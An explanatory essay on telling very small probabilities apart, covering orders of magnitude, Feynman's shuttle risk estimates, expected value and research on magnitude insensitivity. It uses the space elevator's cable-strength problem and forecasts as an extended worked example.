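# Telling Very Small Probabilities Apart: Why One in a Thousand and One in a Million Feel Alike, with the Space Elevator as an Example

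## What a very small probability is, and why the size matters

A very small probability is a chance so low that the event will almost certainly not happen on any one occasion. Lottery jackpots, air crashes and lightning strikes are familiar cases, and forecasts about unbuilt technologies often involve chances just as small. Most people can say that such an event is unlikely but are much worse at saying how unlikely. They often respond to chances of one in a thousand and one in a million in nearly the same way, although the first is a thousand times the second. The difference matters because the sensible amount of money, effort or worry usually depends on it.

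A space elevator, for example, would be a cable from the ground to beyond geostationary orbit (the height, about 36,000 km, at which a satellite stays above one spot on the equator), and vehicles would climb it into space without rockets. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky suggested a version in 1895, and nobody has built one. It is a long-shot technology, meaning one that breaks no known physical law but that informed people think unlikely to appear in the period they are considering. Bentley (2026), in *Just one cable now stands between us and space elevators, say scientists*, writes that the cable must be 50 times stronger than steel and that every attempt to make one has failed. He closes with predictions that elevators could arrive "in just a few years". From this, a reader cannot tell whether the chance of one arriving that soon is nearer one in ten, one in a thousand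 or one in a million.

### Orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so one in a hundred and one in a thousand are one order apart. One in a thousand and one in a million are three orders apart, because you divide by ten three times to get from the first to the second.

Small probabilities are usually better compared by their ratio than by their difference. One in a thousand is a thousand times one in a million, but the difference between them is only about a tenth of a percentage point, a tenth of the gap between 50% and 51%. If a million people each face the same chance of an event, it happens to about 1,000 of them when the chance is one in a thousand, and to about one when it is one in a million.

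The same chance can be written as a percentage (0.1%), a decimal (0.001), a fraction of the form "1 in X" (1 in 1,000) or a rate (1 per 1,000, or 1,000 per million). Each form can be misread. In "1 in X", a bigger X means a smaller chance. In percentages, the zeros are easy to misread: 0.001% is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times smaller than the decimal 0.001. The form also affects how people respond to the chance, even when they read it correctly.

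Public statistics provide an example event for each step of the scale. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Death and Injury Risk* divides 4,371 fire deaths in 2023 by a population of 334,914,895 to get 13.1 deaths per million people, or about 1 in 77,000. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives 41,025 road deaths for 2023. That is a little over nine times as many, so the average American's risk of dying that year was about one order of magnitude higher on the road than from fire. The table also draws on *Births: Final Data for 2024* by Osterman, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), on the US National Weather Service, and on MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, which describes research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra.

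| Chance | Percentage | Decimal | An event of about that chance | Actual rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.1 | A US baby arrives preterm (2024) | 1 in 9.6 | Osterman and colleagues |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.01 | A US woman aged 40–44 gives birth in a year (2024) | 1 in 79 | Osterman and colleagues |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | A US newborn is one of triplets or a larger set (2024) | 1 in 1,400 | Osterman and colleagues |
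| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | A US resident dies in a road crash in a year (2023) | 1 in 8,200 | NHTSA; population from U.S. Fire Administration |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.00001 | A US resident dies in a fire in a year (2023) | 1 in 77,000 | U.S. Fire Administration |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.000001 | Lightning strikes a given US resident in a year (2009–2018 average) | 1 in 1,222,000 | National Weather Service |
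| 1 in 10 million | 0.00001% | 0.0000001 | An airline passenger dies, per boarding, worldwide (2018–2022) | 1 in 13.7 million | MIT News |

The lightning figure is partly an estimate. The agency added an estimated 243 injuries a year to an average of 27 reported deaths, in line with its statement that only about a tenth of victims die.

### Three origins of a small probability

A small probability can come from a count of past cases, a calculation, or someone's judgement. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), where he called the three kinds "statistical", "a priori" and "estimates" respectively.

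Counting past cases works when there are many of them and they resemble the case in hand. But we have to choose which cases count as similar, and that choice can change the answer greatly. Osterman and colleagues report 93.7 births per 1,000 US women aged 30–34, 12.7 per 1,000 at ages 40–44 and 0.12 per 1,000 at ages 50–54. The chance that a woman gives birth this year is therefore about 800 times as high in the youngest of these groups as in the oldest. The difference is smaller for air travel, where the worldwide risk is 1 in 13.7 million boardings, but about 1 in 80 million in the two safer of the study's three groups of countries.

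Small probabilities are also hard to estimate by counting, because there are too few cases to count. The physicist Richard Feynman met this problem while serving on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and he described it in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the day. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if management were right, test flights would produce only successes, which can show that the chance is probably below a certain level but not what it is. If the true chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, for example, a run of 3,000 flights will still be perfect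 about 5% of the time. Ruling out a chance of 1 in a million with the same confidence would take about three million perfect flights.

A probability that can be calculated doesn't have to be estimated from observed cases. In Powerball, an American lottery, a player picks five numbers from 69 and one from 26. There are 11,238,513 ways to choose the five, and multiplying by 26 gives 292,201,338 possible tickets. A ticket's chance of winning the jackpot is therefore 1 in 292,201,338, the odds listed on the North Dakota Lottery's *Powerball* page.

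But a calculated probability is reliable only if the model behind it is right. Knight noted that a die may turn out to be loaded. In the essay *But There's Still a Chance, Right?*, on the site Read the Sequences, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls telling someone that the odds against humans and chimpanzees sharing their DNA by coincidence were about two to the power of 750 million to one. He concedes that people who calculate odds like that must have been wrong far more often than the odds imply. Biologists later revised one of his inputs, the share of DNA the two species have in common, from 98% to 95%. When a calculated probability is extremely small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is often much larger than the probability itself.

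When there is neither a record nor a model, a probability has to come from judgement. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The decision is nearly unique, so there is no table of similar cases, but the manufacturer still forms an opinion of the odds and of how far to trust that opinion. Townsend et al. (2024) read Knight's deepest kind of uncertainty as a question about what is possible at all, whereas statistics deal with what is actual. The probability of a space elevator also has to be judged, because nobody has built one or tried to, and nobody has a formula for the odds that a strong enough material will turn up. One can always construct a record by loosening the definition of a similar case, for instance to include all giant engineering proposals of the past century, but Knight warns that almost anything will form a class if the standard of similarity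 is low enough.

Estimates of very small probabilities are the hardest to check, even when skilled people make them, because the event will probably not happen whichever estimate is right. Suppose one engineer gives a space elevator a one in a thousand chance of being built by 2060, another says one in a million, and 2060 comes without an elevator. Both expected this, one with a probability of 0.999 and the other with 0.999999, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by a ratio of about 1.001 to 1, which is practically no evidence.

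Estimates of a small probability can differ widely even when there is some record to go on. For a failure of the shuttle's main engines, Feynman collected figures of 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent engineer, 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer and 1 in 100,000 from NASA's management. For the loss of a whole shuttle, the working engineers said roughly 1 in 100 and management said 1 in 100,000. Management's figure was a thousand times lower, which is also the ratio between one in a thousand and one in a million. Feynman pointed out that, at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

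### Expected value

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. It is the average result per play over a very long run. A ticket that pays 1 million dollars or nothing has an expected value of 1,000 dollars if the chance of winning is one in a thousand, but only 1 dollar if the chance is one in a million. At a price of 100 dollars, the ticket is a bargain in the first case and loses the buyer 99 dollars on average in the second, though the prize is the same.

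Powerball pays 1 million dollars for matching the first five numbers but not the sixth. The chance of this is 1 in 11,688,054, so the prize adds about 9 cents to the expected value of a 2 dollar ticket. When the prize is fixed and the alternative is nothing, someone who is wrong about the probability by a factor of a thousand is wrong about the expected value by the same factor. Expected value does not settle every choice, since many people sensibly prefer a safe sum to a gamble with the same average.

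### Repeated trials

Very small probabilities add up over repeated trials, at a rate that depends on their size. If an event has probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 trials, an event of probability one in a thousand happens at least once about 63% of the time. The figure is below 100% because some runs of 1,000 trials contain the event more than once and others don't contain it at all. Over the same 1,000 trials, an event of probability one in a million happens at least once about 0.1% of the time, so a planner should expect the first event but still regard the second as unlikely.

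The same reasoning turns yearly risks into lifetime ones. The National Weather Service puts the chance of being struck by lightning at 1 in 1,222,000 in a single year and 1 in 15,300 over an 80-year life. The reasoning also makes changes in risk over time easier to grasp. At the 1968–1977 risk of 1 in 350,000 per flight, a passenger who boarded one flight a day would fly for about 960 years on average before a fatal one. At the recent worldwide rate, the average would be about 37,500 years.

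Events that are very unlikely for any one person happen often in a large population. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, an essay on rare events in the news, quotes a 1989 statement of the "law of truly large numbers", under which a coincidence that happens to one person in a million each day will happen to 250 people a day in a country of 250 million. News of such an event is therefore weak evidence that it is likely for any one person. Large numbers won't make a space elevator likely in the same way, because the world will make few attempts to build one, and those attempts won't be independent, since they will share most of their obstacles.

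### Calibration and discrimination

A long series of judgements by the same person can be checked, even though a single judgement about a unique event is almost impossible to check. Knight himself said that the only way to find the worth of an estimate is to tabulate many estimates against the results. This is mostly done with two measures.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a 1 in 100 chance, about ten of them should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A person can have either without the other. Someone who says 1% for every event in a set where 1% occur is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Someone who says 40% before every event that happens and 20% before every event that does not has perfect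 discrimination but poor calibration.

Calibration is hard to measure for very small probabilities. If a forecaster assigns a probability of one in a million to each of 1,000 independent events, and the real chance of each is one in a thousand, there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens and the forecasts look well calibrated.

### Two errors

People can be confused about small probabilities in at least two ways. Magnitude insensitivity means responding almost equally to small probabilities that differ by large factors, whether or not emotion is involved. Probability neglect means focusing on how good or bad an outcome would be while giving little or no weight to its probability. It typically happens when emotions are strong.

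Yudkowsky's essay describes something close to magnitude insensitivity. He suggests that people treat "no chance" and "a very tiny chance" as different in kind, and that all chances in the second category feel alike because words and symbols can represent such small numbers but feelings cannot. A space agency official makes this error by calmly calling one in a thousand and one in a million both "very unlikely" and offering a space elevator the same modest research grant at either probability. An enthusiast who pictures cheap travel to orbit and wants to fund the elevator whatever the odds is neglecting probability.

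A single response often doesn't show why someone treats two probabilities alike. Someone who offers 5 dollars each for a one-in-a-thousand ticket and a one-in-a-million ticket to ride a space elevator may be excited about the ride or unable to tell the two numbers apart. Replacing the ride with a dull prize of equal worth helps to show which. If the two offers now differ, excitement was probably distracting the person from the odds, and if they are still the same, the person has trouble telling the numbers apart.

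## How unlikely is a space elevator?

A judgement about whether anyone will ever build a space elevator can start from a calculation. Physics determines how strong the cable must be, and laboratories have measured the strength of the candidate materials. No formula answers the other questions, such as whether manufacturers could make enough of the material and whether anyone would pay for it.

### How the cable stays up

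A space elevator would be a cable hanging from above, not a tower standing on the ground. At geostationary height, gravity exactly balances the outward (centrifugal) effect of turning with the Earth. For anything turning with the Earth, the net pull is towards the ground below that height and outwards above it. If the cable reaches far enough past geostationary height and ends in a heavy counterweight, the outward pull on its upper part holds up its lower part. The Russian engineer Yuri Artsutanov published this idea in 1960, and the American engineer Jerome Pearson worked it out in detail in 1975.

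The vehicles, called climbers, would grip the cable and drive up it on electric power. Engineers at the International Space Elevator Consortium (ISEC), an advocacy group, calculate that a climber with a top speed of 235 km an hour would reach geostationary height in seven days. Wright (2023), a member of the group, describes a complete design in *Building the Space Elevator Tether*. His cable is a ribbon 100,000 km long and 10 micrometres thick, about 44 cm wide at the ground and 1.8 m wide at geostationary height. It weighs 3,429 tonnes, has a counterweight of 1,504 tonnes and carries one 20-tonne climber at a time.

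### Why strength decides

Up to geostationary height, each point of the cable holds up the cable beneath it, so the pull grows with height. Designers therefore make the cable thicker as it rises, which keeps the stress (the pull on each unit of cross-section) the same everywhere. The taper ratio is the cross-section at geostationary height, where the cable is thickest, divided by the cross-section at the ground.

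Gassend (2025) derives this ratio in *Non-Equatorial Uniform-Stress Space Elevators*, a paper first published in 2004. Let the material have density ρ and bear a stress σ. Where the cross-section is *A*, the cable carries a pull of σ*A*. A thin slice of height d*h* weighs ρ*Ag* d*h*, where *g* is the net downward pull per kilogram at that height. The cable just above the slice must carry this extra weight, so its cross-section has to be larger by d*A*:

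σ d*A* = ρ*Ag* d*h*, which means d*A*/*A* = (ρ/σ) *g* d*h*

Each slice therefore adds a small percentage to the cross-section, and the percentages compound like interest. Adding them up from the ground to geostationary height gives:

taper ratio = exp(ρ × 4.85 × 10⁷ / σ)

The constant, expressed in joules per kilogram, is the energy needed to raise one kilogram up the cable to geostationary height, about 13.5 kilowatt-hours. It can be calculated from the Earth's mass, size and speed of rotation.

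The formula depends only on σ/ρ, the material's strength for its weight. *Space elevator* (Pugno, 2007) compares three materials. Their strength is given in gigapascals (GPa), and one GPa is roughly the weight of 100 kg on every square millimetre. The table's last column shows how wide a round cable would be at geostationary height if its cross-section at the ground were one square millimetre.

| Material | Strength | Density | Taper ratio | Width at geostationary height |
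|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 5 GPa | 7,900 kg/m³ | about 10³³ | several times the width of Neptune's orbit |
| Kevlar | 3.6 GPa | 1,440 kg/m³ | 2.6 × 10⁸ | about 18 m |
| Ideal carbon nanotube | 100 GPa | 1,300 kg/m³ | 1.9 | about 1.6 mm |

Engineers can correctly call a space elevator "not possible" with either steel or Kevlar, yet the two taper ratios are 25 orders of magnitude apart. Kevlar is only about four times as strong as steel for its weight, but the exponential turns that into a far larger difference in taper ratio. The exponential also helps inventors, because doubling a material's strength for its weight reduces the taper ratio to its square root. A fibre twice as strong as Kevlar for its weight would need a ratio of about 16,000, and one eight times as strong would need about 11.

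Knowing that something isn't possible today therefore gives us very little idea of how far away it is. A taper ratio measures how much better a material has to become, but to get a probability, somebody still has to judge how likely that improvement is.

### Materials in 2025 and 2026

Single molecules are strong enough for a space elevator cable, but long fibres made from them are not. A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a tube, and the review *Wet-spinning of carbon nanotube fibers* gives an individual tube a strength of 120 GPa. In a model the review describes, flaws in the tubes reduce this to 29.2 GPa, the weak grip between tubes in a bundle reduces it further to 11.0 GPa, and poor alignment between bundles leaves the finished fibre with 4.2 GPa.

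Measured fibres are in the same range. *Continuous carbon nanotube fiber with an extremely high average specific strength* (2025) describes a fibre whose properties are uniform over kilometres and whose average strength for its weight is 4.1 million joules per kilogram, the same unit as the constant in the taper formula. Its taper ratio would be about 140,000. Even with no safety margin, a cable of this fibre that could lift Wright's 20-tonne climber would weigh roughly 450 million tonnes, compared with 3,429 tonnes for his design.

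For its weight, that fibre is barely stronger than ordinary carbon fibre. *Novel multifibrillar carbon and oxidation-stable carbon/ceramic hybrid fibers* lists a commercial grade with a strength of 7 GPa and a density of 1,790 kg per cubic metre, or 3.9 million joules per kilogram. The theoretical limit for carbon fibre is 180 GPa. Short samples of nanotube material do somewhat better than the commercial grade. In *Large Improvement of the Mechanical Strength of Carbon Nanotube Films*, researchers raised the strength of a nanotube film from 0.42 to 8.05 GPa by washing, stretching, heating and rolling it.

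Advocates now mostly prefer graphene, the same carbon sheet left flat. A perfect single crystal has a strength of about 130 GPa. Industrial processes tend to produce polycrystalline graphene, a patchwork of small crystals. An advocate recalled in a talk published by Whole Community News (2026) that the group had at first dismissed this form as too weak. The group changed its mind because of a 2013 experiment by Gwan-Hyoung Lee and colleagues. Lee's team laid polycrystalline sheets over tiny holes and pressed down with a microscope probe until the sheets broke. Where the crystals joined well, the strength was 90 to 99 GPa.

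These were microscopic samples, and large samples of almost any material break well below the ideal strength because stress concentrates around flaws. *The Mechanical Behavior of Macroscale Single-crystal Graphene* (2024) cites an earlier test that measured only 3.33 GPa on a centimetre-scale crystal, although its own tests on large crystals gave much higher values.

Stacking the sheets causes another problem. A cable would need thousands of layers. In ISEC's *June-July 2026 Newsletter* (2026), Adrian Nixon, who writes about materials for the advocates, discusses an experiment in which stacks of up to eight layers got weaker as layers were added, because the layers slid over one another. The group had already estimated that the natural attraction between layers is about 35 times too weak to hold a 20-tonne climber without slipping. Nixon proposes joining the layers with spots of diamond-like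 bonding, which would be about as strong as the sheets. Nobody has yet made a long ribbon this way.

### The dispute over flaws

Pugno makes the most developed argument for scepticism. He argues that a cable has so many atoms that even very unlikely defects will occur. When carbon solidifies at high temperature, heat leaves a few atoms missing. He estimates the chance that any one atom is missing at between 2.4 in a billion billion and 1.6 in a billion. But even a light cable of 5,000 kg contains about 2.5 × 10²⁹ atoms, so at least 600 billion will be missing. Some of the gaps will be next to each other by chance, and the longest run will be two to four atoms. A cable is only as strong as its weakest point, and a crack *m* atoms long cuts the strength by a factor of √(1 + *m*). A four-atom crack therefore reduces an ideal strength of 100 GPa to about 45 GPa.

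That limit alone wouldn't rule out an elevator, since Pugno calculated a taper ratio of only about 4.6 at 45 GPa. In 2007 he objected that designers were assuming flawless material, and argued that real cables would be weaker still. He calculated that the ratio would be about 613 at 10 GPa. He answered the question in his subtitle, whether the elevator was out of order, with "at present, yes; but never say never". In *Towards the Artsutanov's dream of the space elevator* (2012) he lowered the maximum to about 35 GPa, but thought that an elevator could still work if engineers designed the cable to tolerate flaws.

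Peter Robinson, an ISEC engineer, estimates that a working strength above 30 million joules per kilogram may be necessary for the cable to be light enough to launch from the Earth. At 35 GPa, Pugno's lower limit, a nanotube cable would break at about 27 million, and engineers would also want a safety margin of 40% or 50%. Graphene is denser, so it would do worse at the same 35 GPa. In Wright's design, the graphene works at 78 GPa, more than twice Pugno's maximum.

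Advocates say the remaining problem is manufacturing. On its page *Space Elevator Tether Materials*, ISEC argues that today's technology could supply every part of an elevator except the cable, and that factories already make polycrystalline graphene in kilometre lengths, though not of the quality a cable needs. Wright adds that production speed has no known upper limit. Progress on fibres also gives the advocates some support. According to *Opportunities for nanomaterials in more sustainable aviation*, the strength and stiffness of nanotube fibres have been doubling every two years. At that pace, fibres would go from their 2025 level to about 33 million joules per kilogram in six years.

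That extrapolation is weak, because the trend has to slow as fibres approach the strength of the flawed tubes inside them. The model in the wet-spinning review gives those tubes a strength of 29.2 GPa, or about 22 million joules per kilogram at Pugno's density, so a fibre would fall short of Robinson's figure even if it lost no strength in assembly. So far, the measurements favour the sceptics, since strength has dropped at almost every step from molecule to fibre, but they don't show that the losses are permanent. The advocates haven't settled on a material. Moore (2026) reported in the New York Post in August that they were about to name polycrystalline graphene as their most promising candidate, and talks at their September conference, listed in ISEC's *Newsletter 2026 October* (2026), also covered carbon nanothreads.

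### What forecasters say

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates for future events. The user AdamKosloff (2018) opened the question *Will a space elevator successfully be built on Earth before 2100?* In December 2024 the combined forecast of 331 people was 9%, with a range of 2% to 18%. In November 2025, with 334 forecasters, it was still 9%.

For another Metaculus question, with a nearer deadline, forecasters estimated the chance that a space elevator or a skyhook would carry a total of 10 tonnes of cargo before 2046. A skyhook is a shorter orbiting cable that doesn't reach the ground, and it needs much less strength. In January 2025, the forecast from 74 people was 4%, with a range of 1% to 11.5%. By November 2025, it was 3%, from 76 people. The chance for an elevator alone must be lower, because skyhooks count too.

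The two forecasts fit together oddly. A constant yearly chance that adds up to 3% by 2046 would add up to about 11% by 2100, slightly more than the forecast for 2100. Together, the forecasts imply that the next twenty years are about as promising as any later twenty, although no suitable material exists yet. Skyhooks may account for most of the 3%, or some forecasters may not distinguish carefully between small percentages.

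Prices on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were higher and less consistent. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will Earth have a Space Elevator before 2055?* stood at 11%, and related questions at 28% for 2060 and 26% for 2065. An elevator built before 2060 would also be built before 2065, so the 2065 probability should be at least as high. Such platforms may be unreliable when the chances are low, but all three prices are far above one in a thousand.

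### Five conditions

A forecaster can also break the question into parts. For an elevator to exist by 2100, at least five things have to happen:

1. Someone makes a material that is strong enough in long pieces, not just in microscopic samples.
2. Factories produce it in bulk. Wright's ribbon needs about 30,000 layers of graphene, each with an area of roughly 100 million square metres, and he gives the fastest current production as 100,000 square metres a year. At that rate one layer would take 1,000 years and the whole ribbon 30 million.
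3. Engineers get the cable into place. Wright would send the first spools up by rocket, unwind them towards the Earth and away from it at the same time, and then thicken this thin pilot cable with small climbers. He calls the method of deployment "still an open issue".
4. The cable survives. It has to be narrow in the lowest 60 km, to escape the wind, but wide at around 1,000 km, where space debris is densest. A wide ribbon can survive many small holes, but one fragment arriving at a shallow angle could slice it across.
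5. Someone pays for it. At present the advocates' budget is tiny. Much of it comes from membership fees, which ISEC's *March 2026 Newsletter* (2026) gives as 50 dollars a year for professionals.

The probability that all five steps succeed is the product of their probabilities, where each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones have. If each is 60%, the product is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, close to the Metaculus forecast. If each is 25%, the product is about one in a thousand. If each is 6.3%, it is about one in a million.

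Three people who put the chance of each step at 60%, 25% and 6.3% might all call the elevator "unlikely". The first two seem to have an ordinary disagreement, but their final answers differ by a factor of 80. The third person's estimate for each step is about a quarter of the second's, yet their final answer is a thousand times lower.

To reach 9%, the five conditions have to average about 62%. Someone who thinks the material has only a one in five chance must believe the other four average 82%. Anyone who finds that too hopeful should give a figure below 9%.

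### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Critics of this method object that it can make almost anything look impossible. People rarely give a step a probability close to 100%, so every extra step lowers the product. If a forecaster splits the same project into ten steps and gives each 60%, the answer drops from 8% to 0.6%, though nothing about the project has changed. Someone in 1961 who listed every step of a Moon landing and gave each a cautious probability could have calculated a tiny chance of success, yet the first landing took place eight years later.

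Forecasters also tend to forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose someone considers each of the five conditions separately and gives each a 25% chance. If a company could spin a strong enough cable, the other conditions would be more likely, because the material would be valuable for aircraft, bridges and much else, and investors would already be building factories. If the chance of each later step then rises to 60%, the total is 0.25 × 0.6⁴, or about 3%, instead of 0.1%. There may also be ways around a step. Robinson notes that a cable made in space from lunar or asteroid material might not need to be as strong, because nobody would have to launch it from Earth.

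The reply is that these are mistakes in the inputs, and the multiplication itself is exact. A forecaster can guard against them by estimating the chance of each step as if the earlier ones had already succeeded, adding up any alternative routes, and comparing the result with a direct guess at the whole. If the two disagree badly, at least one is wrong, and the list of steps helps show which. Leaving steps out, by contrast, makes the answer too high. The five conditions omit, for instance, permission from governments and power for the climbers, which Wright described in mid-2026 as an open question.

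For a deadline of 2100, the objection counts heavily against one in a million. That figure requires a chance of about 6% for every step, including the chance that someone would pay for an elevator once the material, the factories and a working method of deployment all existed. Funding seems more likely than that under those conditions. The objection is much weaker against estimates of one in a hundred, which come from doubting the material and being fairly hopeful about the rest. With 10% for the material and 60% for each later step, the product is 1.3%.

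A nearer deadline lowers every factor. Some press coverage suggests an elevator could be built within five years. That would require a new material, production millions of times faster than Wright's figure, and a method of deployment that nobody has tested. One in a million is a reasonable estimate for that deadline, although an elevator by 2100 may have a chance of one in a hundred or better.

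## Experiments in which large differences in a small chance go unnoticed

To measure magnitude insensitivity, researchers change a small probability by a known factor and record how much people's responses change. The response is often an amount of money, such as the most that someone would pay for insurance. If the possible loss stays the same, insurance against a chance ten times as large has ten times the expected value, so the payment should rise about tenfold. One way to express how close people come to this is:

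sensitivity = log(ratio of the two payments) / log(ratio of the two probabilities)

Economists call this kind of measure an elasticity. It equals 1 if payments rise in proportion to the probability and 0 if they don't rise at all. Someone who would pay 10 dollars to insure against a loss when its chance is one in a million, and 20 dollars when its chance is one in a thousand, has a sensitivity of 0.1. Magnitude insensitivity means a sensitivity close to zero when a small probability changes by a factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand.

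The benchmark of 1 applies only to payments. On a ten-point scale, one danger can't score a thousand times as high as another, so researchers who use ratings can only check whether the scores differ reliably.

### The chemical plant

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and studied what else they needed to know before the figure affected their judgement. Sunstein (2002) describes the central result in a review. Each participant saw one probability, either 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million, and said how much they would pay in insurance premiums. The average payment did not vary among the three probabilities, although the largest was a hundred times the smallest. Payments were also about the same for chances of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

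For the first three probabilities, participants may have named a price that sounded normal for a small policy. If the accident would cost a household 200,000 dollars, the expected loss is 2 dollars at 1 in 100,000 and 2 cents at 1 in 10 million, and nobody has ever bought a policy for 2 cents. This explanation fits the other three probabilities less well. For the same accident, the expected loss is about 308 dollars at 1 in 650 and 3 dollars at 1 in 68,000, and people do distinguish between paying 3 dollars and paying 308. Chance variation could also produce a flat average, since a few very large offers can outweigh the rest, but it would have to hide a hundredfold difference in both sets of probabilities.

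The researchers then tested whether comparing the plant's risk with other risks, such as death in a car accident, would help laypeople judge how safe different plants were. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. In particular, people seem to need scenarios at known points on the probability scale that evoke their own feelings of risk.

A comparison with road deaths shows how this could work. An American's chance of dying in a road crash is about 1 in 8,200 a year. If a plant's yearly chance of killing a neighbour is 1 in 100,000, living near it is about 12 times safer than using the roads. At 1 in 10 million, it is about 1,200 times safer. Most adults have a sense of how dangerous driving is and can judge the plant against it.

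So the participants struggled at least partly because they had nothing to compare the number with. Another possible explanation is that a researcher who places a risk between two carefully chosen scenarios also hints that the differences matter, and some participants may respond to the hint.

### Why a lone number carries no feeling

Kunreuther and colleagues explain their findings with evaluability, a concept from the psychologist Christopher Hsee. A number has high evaluability if people can judge it good or bad, large or small, without comparing it to another number. Most people can judge a room temperature this way, but not the strength of a cable material. A reader who learns that the best long nanotube fibre has a strength of 4.1 million joules per kilogram can't tell whether this is impressive without knowing that a space elevator may require more than 30 million.

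Small probabilities, like cable strengths, are hard to judge in isolation. Someone who reads "1 in 100,000" knows that the chance is small, but 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million are small too. Sunstein gives a closer pair, 7 in 100,000 and 4 in 100,000. Most people would prefer the lower risk if they saw both, but each seems small by itself, so he expects that separate groups, each shown one risk, would pay about the same to remove it.

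People can misjudge a benefit when they have nothing to compare it with. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002), a review of research on rare events with serious consequences, describes an experiment on airport safety in which one group of participants put a value on equipment that would save 150 lives for certain. Other groups put a value on equipment that would save only a percentage of the 150, from 85% to 98%. The groups that saw a figure above 90% valued the equipment more highly than the group that was offered all 150 lives. A figure of 98% is clearly close to the maximum, whereas 150 lives has no obvious maximum to judge it by. The original researchers attributed the result to the strongly positive feeling that a phrase such as "98% success rate" carries.

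People who saw the two offers together would probably not make this mistake. Evaluability can therefore be tested by showing people two probabilities side by side. If the problem is the lack of a comparison, they should respond to the difference.

### Side-by-side comparisons

The test needs a standard for how much the response should change. For risks of death, economists derive one from expected utility theory, in which people choose the option with the highest average satisfaction, or utility. Let *p* be a person's chance of dying this year and *w* their wealth. Let *u*(*w*) be the utility of living with that wealth, and *v*(*w*) the smaller utility of dying and leaving it to others. The person's expected utility is:

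(1 − *p*) *u*(*w*) + *p* *v*(*w*)

A safety measure that cuts *p* by a small amount Δ raises this by Δ × [*u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*)]. Paying a small sum *t* for the measure lowers it by about *t* × [(1 − *p*) *u*′(*w*) + *p* *v*′(*w*)], where *u*′ and *v*′ are the extra utility from one more dollar in each case. The most that the person would pay is the sum at which the gain and the loss are equal:

*t* = Δ × [*u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*)] / [(1 − *p*) *u*′(*w*) + *p* *v*′(*w*)]

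The fraction on the right doesn't contain Δ, so a cut in risk three times as large should be worth three times as much, as long as the payment is small compared with the person's wealth.

Economists divide what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death by the size of that reduction, and call the result the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay 500 dollars to lower their own risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay 5 million dollars to prevent one expected death. This value can be used to check surveys, because it would be the same for every size of risk reduction if payments were proportional to the reduction. In Krupnick (2001), *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity*, a survey about reducing the risk of death over the next ten years, the implied value ranged from about 1.2 million to 3.8 million Canadian dollars, depending on the size of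 the change in risk. A government that used such a survey to decide how much to spend on clean air could get an answer three times as large by asking about a different change in risk.

Sunstein reports that responses were weak even in several studies that showed the same people risks of different sizes. In a British survey from 1985, more than 40% of respondents offered the same amount to reduce a risk of death even when its probability varied greatly. In a later study by some of the same researchers, people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious road injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. The theory implies they would pay three times as much. On the scale at the start of this section, their sensitivity was about 0.17. If it stayed the same over larger differences, they would pay about three times as much to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk as to remove a one-in-a-million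 risk.

Other surveys in his review found that people responded little to the size of the risk from eating oysters or from pesticide residues on fresh produce. In a survey about hazardous waste, people offered less money for larger reductions in the risk of death.

People have a good reason to offer less than a proportional amount for a larger reduction in risk when that amount would take a large part of their income. If someone would pay 500 dollars to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, proportionality implies 50,000 dollars for a reduction of 1 in 100, which few households can spare. But a limited budget explains very little in the road injury study. At the same rate, reductions of 4 and 12 in 100,000 would be worth 200 and 600 dollars, and people would pay less to avoid an injury than to avoid death.

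Seeing two risks side by side therefore helps people tell which is larger, but it doesn't reliably get them to act on how much larger it is.

### Insurance with large sums at stake

Most of these studies asked hypothetical questions, and people may answer carelessly when they don't have to pay. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) ran an insurance experiment with large sums at stake and very small probabilities of loss. Some probabilities were exact and others were ambiguous, meaning participants could not know precisely how likely the loss was. Raising the ambiguous probability by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect on what people were willing to pay. Even if payments had doubled, the sensitivity would have been only 0.1.

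Ambiguity makes this result a little easier to defend. Someone who distrusts a probability has reason to adjust their payment less than proportionally when it changes, because their doubts remain. A flat response to exact probabilities, as in the chemical plant experiment, is harder to justify.

The average payment also conceals the difference between the many people who would pay nothing for insurance and the many others who would pay surprisingly large amounts. Ambiguity reduced the share who paid nothing and increased the payments of the rest. Neither group needs to consider the probability closely, since the first has dismissed the loss and the second is determined to avoid it.

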